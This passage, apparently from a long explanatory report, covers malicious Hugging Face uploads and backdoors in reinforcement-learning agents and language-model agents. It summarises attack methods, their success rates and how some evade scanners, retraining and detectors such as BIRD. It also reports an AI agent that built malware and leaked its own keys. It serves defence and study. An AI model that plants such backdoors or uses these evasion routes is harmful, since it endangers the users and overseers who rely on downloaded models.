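Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with an antivirus program. It also lists the functions and classes that each pickle file imports, which it finds by reading the file's instructions without running them. Its warnings are based on lists of safe and unsafe imports that the company describes as a best effort, and it says the scan is not foolproof.

Zhou found that the scanner raised an alert for imports on its list of dangerous functions, but not for functions on neither of these lists. Large libraries contain many functions, and some of the unlisted ones can be combined to do what a forbidden function does. Blocking everything except approved imports would close this gap but cause more false alarms. Hugging Face has since added scans by outside security companies, including Protect AI and JFrog.

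The safetensors format prevents this problem, at least for weights, because its files contain no instructions to run. Each file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file if the listed arrays do not exactly fill the rest of it. An attacker therefore cannot append a program at the end.

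The safetensors guarantee covers only the weights file, so a repository can still hold a malicious script next to it. A backdoor stored in the weights consists of ordinary numbers, which neither the format nor the scanners would reject. The standard Stable-Baselines3 archive for agents does not use safetensors, and converting `policy.pth` alone would leave the `data` file and the normalisation statistics as they are.

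### Settings files that run code

Configuration files can be dangerous even though they are text, because some programs act on what they contain. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, a configuration file directed the transformers library to a malicious pickle in a different repository, so the repository the user had chosen contained nothing for the scanner to flag.

Attackers have also used configuration files in practice. In November 2026 JFrog found a fake language model whose `config.json` pointed the loading library to Python files in the same repository for its model classes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the attacker's code ran before the library had read any weights, if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`, the equivalent consent option in transformers. Storing the weights as safetensors would therefore not have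 prevented the attack. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

A user who refuses consent can also be exposed if the library has a flaw. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three such flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. The month before, Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw with the same general effect.

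Agents' settings files carry a related risk. The racing agent's `args.yml` and `config.yml` use YAML, a text format in which a tag can specify a Python object to create. A safe loader rejects these tags, but a permissive one processes them and can call a function chosen by the file's author. RL Baselines3 Zoo writes some of its own settings with such tags, so its scripts have used a permissive loader. Anyone who runs a stranger's agent through these scripts should treat its settings files as code and read them first.

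### Malicious uploads in 2026

The largest recent case by download count was Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that the security company HiddenLayer found on 7 May 2026. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its model card almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that on Windows the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The code that fetched the attacker's commands was in a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum.

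The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two automatically generated patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown. Attackers can inflate these numbers, so popularity is weak evidence that a repository is safe. Hugging Face removed the repository, but HiddenLayer found almost the same script in six others that a different account had uploaded on 24 April, 13 days earlier.

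Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported a wave of counterfeit models in October, among them a supposed copy of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network at all. Running the model to see whether it works is the simplest test and would expose a fake like this, but only after its code had run.

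In a November campaign, the attacker was more careful and used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. GGUF loaders ignore anything after the last array of weights, so the attacker appended a remote-control program for Windows there, where it stayed inactive. Later the attacker changed the chat template, a small piece of text processing stored in the same file, so that the model's output would include a request to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who checked the file on the first day would have found a working model and a harmless template.

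Düzgün found this campaign by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for language models, where it showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the copy without downloading it, by comparing its published hash with that of the known malicious file. Removing a model from one site does not remove copies on other sites or on users' computers.

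Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, but Düzgün's scan looked only for hidden bytes and manipulated templates in one file format. A 2023 study by Kathikar and colleagues ran automated code scanners on GitHub repositories linked to Hugging Face models. People usually credit it with the claim that over 40% of externally sourced models have exploitable vulnerabilities, but the scanners examined source code, not weights files, so the figure does not mean that two in five models are dangerous to load. A scanner's warning is also weaker evidence than a working attack. In Zhou's review, only about one in ten unsafe calls was exploitable through official usage.

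### No known case of a backdoored agent

None of these incidents involved a reinforcement-learning policy with a backdoor in its weights, and there appears to be no public report of one. The closest example is Zhou's moon-landing agent, a demonstration in which malicious code ran during loading, so the policy itself did not need to behave any differently.

The lack of reports is some evidence that such attacks are rare. The attackers in these cases mostly wanted passwords, money or control of a computer, and malicious code provides these directly. A backdoor in a policy is useful to an attacker only if someone uses the agent for something valuable and the attacker can show it the trigger. Most public agents play games or control simulated robots, so attackers would gain little from backdooring them.

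It is weak evidence, though, because the methods that uncovered the other attacks would mostly miss this one. Düzgün's tool removes hidden bytes and suspicious templates from a file but leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would survive. A backdoored policy does not have to contact an outside server or install a program, and its owner may blame an occasional disastrous episode on bad luck or the wrong normalisation statistics. Freund found the xz backdoor because logins took half a second too long, but a policy with altered weights performs the same number of calculations as the original, so it takes practically the same time to choose an action.

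## Attack experiments: backdoors that the published code does not reveal

Researchers have built many backdoored agents in the laboratory, though none appears to have turned up in public. They choose a trigger and a target action (what the agent should do when the trigger appears), plant the backdoor, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without the trigger. Depending on the attack, the attacker alters the finished weights, a library used in training, or something the agent learns from, such as an opponent, a dataset or a simulator. In each case, the training script and settings that the publisher uploads can be clean.

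### Weights altered after honest training

InfrectroRL, one of two attacks by Vyas and colleagues, is the method mentioned earlier for altering a model's weights after training. The attacker needs no access to the original training run but must know the network's structure and observation format, which are normally available in a public repository.

The researchers tested InfrectroRL on PPO agents for six Atari games, using 150 episodes and three measures. Clean data accuracy, a name taken from image classification, is the altered agent's average score without the trigger, as a percentage of the original agent's score. The attack effectiveness rate is the percentage by which the score falls when the trigger appears. The attack success rate is the share of actions in triggered episodes that are the target action. For example, if an agent scored 100 points before the alteration, scores 85 after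 it, and scores 0 with the trigger because it repeats the target action throughout, its three results are 85%, 100% and 100%.

| Game | Normal score kept | Fall in score with trigger | Target action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.25% |
| Breakout | 100% | 98.67% | 99.86% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 73.41% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 94.36% | 75.63% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 87.25% | 97.64% | 100% |
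| Qbert | 85.21% | 100% | 100% |

The trigger gave the attacker almost complete control in every game, but the damage to the agent's score varied. In Space Invaders, the agent took the target action every time and still kept about a quarter of its score. In further tests on four games, the choice of target action made little difference to the score. Vyas and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that repeats any single action soon gets stuck in a corner. The size of the trigger also made little difference.

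The results have no error margins, so it is unclear how much they would vary between agents for the same game. The normal scores of exactly 100% are also a little odd, because 150 episodes of a game like Space Invaders would rarely give the same average twice. Either the measure is capped at 100%, or the altered weights had no effect on normal play. Two existing defences failed to restore the altered agents.

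### Would a user notice the lower score?

In three of the six games, a user who checks only the normal score would see no sign of the backdoor. The score fell most in Qbert, so the backdoor is easiest to notice there.

Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* has a published score of 15,542.50 ± 2,987.58. If InfrectroRL reduced this agent to 85.21% of its score, the average would fall by about 2,300 points. Suppose that the publisher and the user each test ten episodes, and that the spread between episodes stays the same. The standard error of the difference between their averages is then

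$$\sqrt{\frac{2988^2}{10} + \frac{2988^2}{10}} \approx 1336.$$

The expected fall is only 1.72 standard errors, and a conventional test at the 5% level requires 1.96, so the test would detect the altered agent about 40% of the time. If the user plays 150 episodes, the chance of detection rises to about 65%, but the publisher's ten episodes then limit the comparison. If both play 150, the expected fall is more than six standard errors, and the user would almost certainly detect it.

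So a trusted reference score can expose this kind of loss, but only if it is precise and belongs to the same weights. Scores of other agents for the same game are much less useful because they vary widely. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained clean Qbert agents with five different seeds. The agents' average score was 17,322, with a standard deviation of 1,773, or about 10% of the average. A new agent that scored 15% below this average would not look very suspicious. For Pac-Man, the standard deviation was 38% of the average. Public uploads vary even more. For example, another repository titled *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* lists a score of 570 ± 193.

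An attacker who republishes an agent also writes the new model card. They can report the altered agent's true, lower score, which any user can reproduce. A user would have to look up the original publisher's score to notice the drop, and even then the wrong wrapper or game version could explain the difference.

### A training library that plants the backdoor

TrojanentRL, the other attack by Vyas and colleagues, uses the malicious rollout buffer described earlier. The attacker only has to get the developer to install an altered library, which then changes some of the stored observations and rewards during training. The attacker never touches the agent or the developer's training script.

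The researchers trained agents on the same six games for 80 million steps each. The library altered 0.020% to 0.025% of the samples, or roughly 16,000 to 20,000 per agent. In Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, the trained agents took the target action at least 96% of the time when the trigger appeared.

The attack worked much less well in the other three games. The agents took the target action 31% of the time in Qbert, 30% in Breakout and 23% in Space Invaders. Breakout has four actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action 25% of the time. The trigger still reduced scores in these games by 41% to 78%, so it disrupted the agents without giving the attacker much control over them. TrojDRL, an older attack that requires access to the training program, succeeded 27% to 33% of the time in the same three games. The weakness therefore probably comes from the way both attacks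 manipulate rewards, not from hiding the attack in a library.

Normal scores ranged from 76% of the benign agent's score in Seaquest to 100% in Pong. The 24% loss in Seaquest is larger than any in the InfrectroRL tests, but it may be harder to recognise, because a developer who trains a new agent has no clean original to compare it with and may conclude that the run went badly.

### When all the files match

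Matching code, settings and weights do not prove that a model is clean, because a faithful re-run with the altered library reproduces the backdoor. The publisher may not know about the alteration, and so can describe the training truthfully and still release an agent with a backdoor.

Reading the publisher's code would not reveal the problem either. A typical training script only calls the library, and the repository lists the library's name and version. A modified copy can have the same version number, so the auditor would have to compare the installed library with a trusted copy.

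Vyas and colleagues conclude that TrojanentRL withstands every defence that relies on retraining or fine-tuning. This is true only if the user retrains with the altered library. Someone who retrains from scratch with a clean copy gets an agent without this backdoor. The new weights will differ from the published ones, but this alone does not show that the original library was malicious.

The same problem arises when an attacker corrupts the training environment or outside data, because an exact repetition of the run will include the corrupted part.

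### A downloaded opponent

Agents for competitive games learn by playing against other agents, and developers can download these opponents instead of training their own. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious opponent can plant a backdoor in a learning agent using only legal moves, without access to that agent's observations, rewards or weights. They call this the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack.

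The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the learning agent happens to respond with the actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. In Boxing, for example, it stops punching and moves its head into the learning agent's fist. This increases the learning agent's reward, so it gradually learns to repeat the response. Afterwards, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it.

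Liu and colleagues report a success rate above 90% and a fall in return of more than 80%, with only 3% of the training data corrupted. These are the best results from a wide range. The researchers tested three games, two training algorithms and two types of network, which makes 12 combinations, and only one of them exceeded 90%:

| Game | Success with a memory network (LSTM) | Success with an image network (CNN) |
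|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 86.5–91.3% | 33.8–35.0% |
| Surround | 83.2–84.4% | 53.4–67.3% |
| Pong | 39.0–48.0% | 31.4–34.4% |

The attack works better on networks with memory, probably because the reward for the desired response comes several steps later. It also works better in Boxing than in Pong, where a player can do well while paying little attention to the opponent.

The large fall in return also depends on frequent triggers. The Boxing agent with the 91.3% success rate had an average return of 82.6 without triggers, 67.9 when triggers took up 10% of the test, and 13.1 when they took up 30%.

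The 3% figure appears to be the probability that the opponent starts a trigger at each normal step. Since each trigger lasts four steps, triggers would take up roughly a tenth of the training, and the deliberate losing would add to that.

The attack can also weaken the agent's normal play. A Pong agent with an image network had a return of 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after training against the malicious opponent at the 3% setting. At 1%, its normal return was 18.8 and the attack's success rate was almost unchanged, at about 33%. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would therefore choose the lower setting for this agent.

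Further training against honest opponents helped only a little. For one Surround agent, 128,000 additional steps reduced the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. However, the malicious opponent has to keep track of its score and switch between behaviours, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. It would need some accompanying code, which a careful user could read.

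### Poisoned datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience instead of acting in an environment. An attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing an altered dataset. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this threat, in *BAFFLE*. They altered 10% of the records in four public datasets, three for simulated robots and one for simulated driving, by adding a trigger and giving high rewards to bad actions.

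They then trained agents with nine algorithms, and none was immune. Without the trigger, performance fell by only 3.4% on average. A trigger lasting 20 steps reduced the average return by 63.2% for the hopping robot, 53.9% for the running robot, 64.7% for the walking robot and 47.4% for the car. In the robot tasks, 20 steps is about 2% of a full episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. Twenty triggered steps in a row did more damage than 20 scattered through the episode, perhaps because a robot can recover from a single bad movement.

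Altering 10% of a dataset means changing many records, about 100,000 of a million for the running robot, whereas TrojanentRL altered at most one sample in 4,000. A fixed dataset is also easier to check than experience that an agent generates as it learns, because a user can compare the file with a trusted original, but this doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker. *CS-GBA* (2026) is a recent example of continuing research on dataset attacks.

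### Untrusted simulators

Most agents generate their own experience, usually in a simulator written by someone else. Rathbun and colleagues studied what a malicious simulator could do if it receives the agent's actions and returns observations but cannot see or change the rewards. This restriction is realistic because many users calculate rewards in their own code.

In their attack, called Daze, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent takes the target action, training continues as if nothing had happened. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Let $V$ be the return the agent can expect when it controls its own actions, and $V_{\text{random}}$ the return it can expect after a few random ones. Ignoring the trigger then costs the agent

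$$V - V_{\text{random}},$$

which is positive in almost any task worth training for. The attacker doesn't need to know what the task is. Rathbun and colleagues proved that, if random behaviour is never optimal, every optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. Every such policy is also optimal in the clean simulator, so an attacker does not have to sacrifice normal performance. Real training rarely finds a perfectly optimal policy, so the experiments are still needed.

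The experiments support the theory fairly well. In three simulated robot tasks with triggers in 1% of the steps, agents came close to the target action in 92% to 99% of triggered states. In four Atari games with triggers in 0.3% of the steps, the success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%. Normal returns mostly stayed within the usual variation between training runs. The backdoored hopping robot did slightly better than its clean counterpart, with a return of 2,322 compared with 2,085.

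The attack was easier in one respect in the robot tasks, because the researchers added an extra number to each observation to mark the trigger. A user might well ask what this number is for. In the Atari games, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code users can read, but warn that an attacker could disguise the changes as domain randomisation, the common practice of randomly varying a simulator to make agents more robust.

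### A pretrained model of the world

Some users replace the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. They can download it and train their own policy on its predictions. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such models. The user's code, rewards and data were clean, and the trigger never appeared during the user's training.

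For a simulated walking robot, a policy trained on the altered model had a normal return of 961, practically the same as the 958 of a policy trained on a clean model. When a red patch, the trigger, appeared in the image, the return fell to 42. The patch did not affect the policy trained on a clean model, so the patch alone did not cause the drop. The backdoor also worked when a user trained the same robot to run instead of walk. The trigger reduced that policy's return from 445 to 40, although only four of the robot's six joints moved as the attacker intended.

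Results for a four-legged robot were weaker. The trigger controlled eight of its 12 joints, and the normal return was 26% lower than with a clean world model. The attacker also needs a different attack depending on whether the user trains a policy or uses the world model to search for good actions. In one task, very faint triggers reduced the average normal success rate from 81% to 45%, with large differences between runs.

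### How training settings change vulnerability

A clean training configuration can make a backdoor easier or harder to plant. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied settings that preserve plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning during a long training run. They examined 14,664 cases, combining seven such settings and five mixtures of them with four existing attacks and nine simulated tasks.

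The settings had little effect on the success of attacks during the original training, but most of them made attacks less successful when the attacker downloaded a finished agent, trained it further to add a backdoor, and republished it. Weight clipping, which limits the size of individual weights, reduced the success rate of these later attacks by about 17% on average, but also reduced normal performance by about 20%.

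By contrast, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that can change slightly without making the network much worse, increased the attack's success rate in the robot tasks from 17.8% to 32.6%. It also improved normal performance. Ma and colleagues suggest that SAM strengthens the training signal from the backdoor and makes the result more stable. One mixture that included SAM raised the success rate to 41.8%.

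Even this is far below InfrectroRL's 99%, though the tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. An attacker who trains a downloaded agent further can also choose whichever settings work best, so cautious settings in the original run give users little protection. Backdoor training normally produced unusually sharp changes in the training loss, but SAM removed almost all of this sharpness, so it may also hide the attack from someone monitoring the run.

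### The threat models compared

The attacks require quite different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs | Effect of the trigger | Normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfrectroRL | Finished weights | A copy of the agent and a place to publish it | Target action over 99% of the time | 85–100% of the original score |
| TrojanentRL | A training library | A developer who installs the altered library | Target action 23–100% of the time | 76–100% of a benign agent's score |
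| Supply-Chain Backdoor | An opponent's behaviour | A developer who trains against the opponent | Desired response 31–91% of the time | Down 19% for one Pong agent |
| BAFFLE | 10% of a dataset | A developer who trains on the dataset | Return falls by 47–65% on average | Down 3.4% on average |
| Daze | A simulator | A developer who trains in the simulator | Target action 92% to nearly 100% of the time | Mostly within normal variation |
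| World-model attack | A pretrained world model | A developer who builds on the model | Return of trained policies falls by 60% to over 99% | 74–100% of the clean return |

InfrectroRL is probably the easiest attack in the table to carry out, because anyone with an account on a model repository can publish an altered agent. It is also the only one that does not interfere with training, so retraining with the published inputs produces a clean agent. With the other five, retraining with the same library, opponent, dataset, simulator or world model is likely to reproduce the backdoor.

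Attacks on training can reach many more people, because one compromised library or simulator, if popular, could affect every agent trained with it, including those from reputable publishers. But more people may also read its code, and the attacker has to get the change into a release or persuade developers to install a fake version. The torchtriton incident shows that developers can end up installing a fake package.

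### Simulated games and hand-picked attackers

Nearly all these experiments took place in simulation. The researchers chose the games, triggers and target actions themselves, and often trained the victim too. Failed attacks are also less likely to be published. The success rates therefore show what an attacker can achieve under favourable conditions, and cannot be converted into the probability that a downloaded agent has a backdoor.

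Triggers are easier to deliver in simulation. In an Atari experiment, researchers can write the trigger's pixels directly into the image. An attacker facing a real robot has to place something in front of its camera, where distance, angle and lighting vary, and usually cannot control its other sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes this limited control as a problem that earlier research had overlooked. On a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, its printable triggers worked better than existing attacks, which suggests that an attack that succeeds in a simulator will not automatically succeed on a real robot.

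Rathbun and colleagues also moved two of their agents from simulation to real robots. A wheeled robot that normally crossed an intersection safely accelerated into another robot when the trigger was present. A second robot, meant to deliver a ball to a table, turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. The researchers believe these were the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to cause harmful behaviour in physical robots. They provide videos and speed measurements but no success rate for the physical tests, so their evidence shows that such an attack can work but not how reliably.

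Similar backdoors work in agents that do office-style tasks. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested language-model agents that use software tools. After the researchers poisoned 5% of the training examples, further reinforcement learning made the agents better at their normal tasks but did not remove the backdoor.

A real attacker can be selective too, which weakens the objection about hand-picked conditions. They can try several games, triggers and target actions in private and publish only the agent that works best. An attack that fails in half of all games is still useful to someone who needs it to work in one. But the attacker has less control over where the victim will use the agent and whether the trigger can reach it there.

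## Detection experiments: can a user find a backdoor in a downloaded policy?

The user of a downloaded agent could look for a backdoor themselves. The largest controlled test of whether this works is TrojAI, a programme the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests. In each round, a test team trained many models, some with backdoors and some without. It published some of the models, with labels showing which had backdoors, and kept the rest on a server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams then submitted detection programs, which had to estimate the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor.

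Most rounds used models that process images, language or computer files, but four used reinforcement-learning agents.

### How the TrojAI agents were made

In LavaWorld, the agent crosses a small grid to reach a green square. A line of lava with one gap blocks the way, and the agent sees only the 7 by 7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as small whole numbers. When the trigger changes all these numbers, for example by adding 50 to each, a backdoored agent walks into the lava.

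Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) describe the training in more detail in *Backdoors in DRL* (deep reinforcement learning). Each backdoored agent learned in ten copies of the environment at once. Eight were normal, and the other two contained the trigger and rewarded the agent for entering lava instead of reaching the goal.

A user who measures only ordinary performance would not detect the backdoor in the LavaWorld agents. The clean agents reached the goal in 98% of ordinary episodes, and the backdoored ones in 98% or 99%, depending on the type of network. With the trigger, the backdoored agents entered the lava 98% of the time. The ordinary scores match partly because the researchers stopped training both kinds of agent at the same score. But the backdoor also made little difference to how often training succeeded. In a larger set of training runs that included the failures, about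 93% of the runs with a backdoor reached a 95% success rate on the ordinary task, compared with 92% of the clean runs.

To activate the LavaWorld trigger, an attacker must change the sensor data before it reaches the network. The other three environments use what Ashcraft and colleagues call in-distribution triggers, which are natural-looking patterns that could occur in the environment but rarely do. An attacker can produce one by arranging objects in the agent's surroundings.

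Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over the grid, and the trigger is five of them arranged in a cross. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must choose the same object at the end. The walls have random colours, and one colour pattern makes a backdoored agent choose the wrong object. The fourth environment is a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, in which a wheeled robot drives to a green target and avoids a red hazard while other objects move around. If two of these objects keep fixed positions relative to the robot, for example one on each side, a backdoored robot drives to the hazard.

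A user is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. The main Colorful Memory trigger covers nine wall squares, each with six possible colours, so there are $6^9 = 10{,}077{,}696$ patterns. If every pattern is equally likely, a user who runs a million ordinary episodes has about a 9% chance of seeing the trigger. The researchers also trained the agents to behave normally when the colours almost matched the pattern, so a near match would not reveal the backdoor.

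Natural-looking triggers can be hard to plant. In Randomized LavaWorld, only 99 of 741 attempts produced an agent that responded reliably to the trigger, but with the wheeled robot, 239 of 240 did.

### Scores on the hidden agents

TrojAI's main measure in later rounds was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

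| Environment | Trigger | Effect on a backdoored agent | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Altered numbers in the observation | Walks into lava | 0.98–1.00 for three weight-analysis methods |
| Randomized LavaWorld | A cross of five lava squares | Walks into the cross | 0.989, average of 19 detectors |
| Colorful Memory | A pattern of wall colours | Chooses the wrong object | 0.947, average of 17 detectors |
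| Safety Gymnasium | Two objects in fixed positions around the robot | Drives to the hazard | 0.950, average of 8 detectors |

These scores are impressive, especially for the natural-looking triggers. The averages are inflated, though, because they include only detectors that had already passed a quality threshold, normally an AUC of at least 0.85.

A high AUC is also less useful than it looks to someone with a single download. AUC measures how well a detector ranks many agents, but this user needs to know whether one agent's score is high enough to worry about. In Randomized LavaWorld, six detectors from one team ranked the agents almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.999, but their probabilities were not very reliable. Their average cross-entropy, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, was 0.448. A perfect detector would score 0, and one that gave every agent a probability of 50%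 would score 0.69.

The detectors made more mistakes on agents that were good at their task. In Safety Gymnasium, the selected detectors correctly classified about 94% of the agents with an ordinary success rate below 98.5%, but only about 84% of those above it. Colorful Memory showed a similar difference between agents with low and high ordinary rewards. The two rounds contained only 80 and 48 agents, so other differences between the agents could explain part of this. If the pattern is real, detectors are less accurate on the agents with the best scores, which are the ones users mostly download.

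NIST's *Results* page warns that a detector's score applies only to the test dataset and does not measure the detector's general quality. A detector that works on LavaWorld agents may therefore fail on a racing agent.

### Comparing the weights with known examples

Weight analysis, the method used for the LavaWorld scores in the table, examines an agent's weights without running the agent. The analyst first collects agents for the same task, some known to be clean and others known to have a backdoor. They calculate statistics from each agent's weights, such as the average, spread and largest value in every layer. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart using these statistics, and apply it to the unknown agent.

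One TrojAI method uses the weights themselves instead of statistics. If $\theta$ is the list of an agent's weights, the classifier calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \theta + b)}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers it has learned from the known agents. In practice it uses only the 1,000 most informative weights. Its best versions had an AUC of 1.00 in LavaWorld, 0.89 in Randomized LavaWorld and 0.56 in a round with object-detection models, where it did little better than guessing.

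The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, which makes it hard to compare weights one by one. If someone swaps two neurons together with all their connections, the network behaves as before, but the list of weights changes. The 500th weight can therefore have different functions in two agents that started from different random weights. One solution is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. For small networks that recognise handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting can also destroy useful information. In another round, it lowered the AUC for one type of image network from a perfect 1.0 to 0.80.

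The main obstacle for an ordinary user is getting enough agents already known to be clean or backdoored. The LavaWorld classifier was trained on 238. The racing agent described earlier took up to about nine hours to train, so training 238 like it could take 89 days on one similar machine. The user would also have to plant backdoors in some of these agents without knowing what kind to imitate. Fewer examples may sometimes be enough. With small image classifiers, the sorting method had an AUC above 0.95 after training on 20 models, and it still worked when the test models had a different trigger from the training models.

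Once the classifier exists, using it is quick. One team's program checked all the LavaWorld models in the test in about ten minutes. But the result is only a probability that a model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify the trigger, so the user can't confirm the suspicion by showing the trigger to the agent.

The TrojAI agents also acquired their backdoors during training, so detection scores on them do not show whether a classifier would recognise InfrectroRL, which changes the weights of a finished agent. A user with a trusted copy of the original agent doesn't need a classifier to detect such a change, because subtracting one set of weights from the other shows every difference. Reese and colleagues similarly say that detection in a model someone has trained further is much easier when the analyst can compare it with the model it started from.

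### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger. *BIRD*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, presents the best-known method for doing this in reinforcement learning. It is for users who have a finished agent and a clean environment but no access to the original training.

BIRD relies on the agent's value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect. Algorithms such as PPO train this network together with the policy. During a typical backdoor attack, the attacker pays the agent a false reward for the target action, so the value network learns to expect a high reward when the trigger is present. BIRD looks for a change to the observations that produces such an expectation. In simplified form, it searches for the change $\Delta$ that maximises

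$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s + \Delta,\ \pi(s + \Delta))\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $Q(s, a)$ is the estimated future reward for taking action $a$ after observation $s$. The search favours small, compact changes because most attackers use small, compact triggers.

A clean agent will also have some $\Delta$ that raises the estimate, so BIRD tests what the change does to the real reward. It runs the agent with and without $\Delta$ and calculates

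$$\varphi = \frac{\text{average return with } \Delta - \text{average return without } \Delta}{\text{largest possible difference in return}}.$$

BIRD reports a backdoor if $\varphi$ is −0.9 or lower. For example, the backdoored Breakout agents in the experiments had an average return of 298 normally and 8 with the true trigger. If the largest possible difference were 300, $\varphi$ would be about −0.97. The return is close to zero when a large one was expected, which should rarely happen with a well-trained clean agent.

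Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine main settings, each with five clean and five backdoored agents. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every backdoor without a false alarm. BIRD did much better than two methods designed for image classifiers, but its scores varied between settings. In Qbert it scored 0.909, which means it found all five backdoored agents and wrongly flagged one of the five clean ones. In a game where one simulated human tries to run past another, it scored 0.667, which means it misclassified at least three of the ten agents.

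BIRD can also repair an agent. It finds the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, resets 10 to 30 of them, and trains the agent further with the trigger present and the correct rewards. It also limits how far the policy can change, which protects the agent's normal performance.

| Average return of backdoored agents | Breakout | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play, before repair | 298 | 13,488 | 1,719 |
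| With the trigger, before repair | 8 | 150 | 146 |
| With the trigger, after ordinary further training | 11 | 173 | 159 |
| With the trigger, after BIRD | 269 | 12,694 | 1,686 |
| Normal play, after BIRD | 320 | 13,389 | 1,741 |

These agents had backdoors from TrojDRL, the older training-time attack. Ordinary further training in a clean environment, which many users would try first, barely helped. This is probably because the trigger never appeared during that training, so the agent's response to it was not corrected.

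BIRD also performed fairly well against variations of the attack. In Space Invaders, its F1 scores ranged from 0.833 to 1 for triggers of different shapes and sizes and for different amounts of altered training data.

But BIRD was one of the two defences that failed against InfrectroRL in the tests by Vyas and colleagues. The other was SHINE, which also retrains the policy. BIRD probably failed because InfrectroRL never gives a false reward, so the value network may have learned nothing unusual about the trigger. An attacker could get a similar result with a conventional backdoor by publishing the backdoored policy with a clean value network, a possibility Chen and colleagues also consider.

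The threshold of −0.9 could also cause BIRD to miss a working backdoor. InfrectroRL's trigger reduced the score in Space Invaders by about 73%. If the largest possible difference equals the normal score, even the exact trigger would give a $\varphi$ of only about −0.73, and BIRD would classify the agent as clean. A less strict threshold would catch this case but also flag more clean agents.

BIRD can handle triggers that consist of an opponent's actions, as can PolicyCleanse, an earlier method for competitive games. PolicyCleanse trains an opponent to imitate possible triggers and checks whether the agent responds harmfully (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*). This could help someone who has trained an agent against a downloaded opponent, but it needs a lot of computing power and does not apply to agents that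 play alone.

Finding an input that makes an agent fail doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojans" for weaknesses that arise in clean models by accident, for example when an image model learns to associate cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these too, so a user may have good reason to reject an agent with such a weakness, but would be wrong to accuse its publisher of an attack.

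### Filtering the observations

A user could also leave the agent as it is and remove the trigger from its observations. In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a filter that learns what normal observations look like. It collects samples from a clean environment and finds the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of a matrix $U$ represent these directions, the filter replaces each observation $s$ with, in essence,

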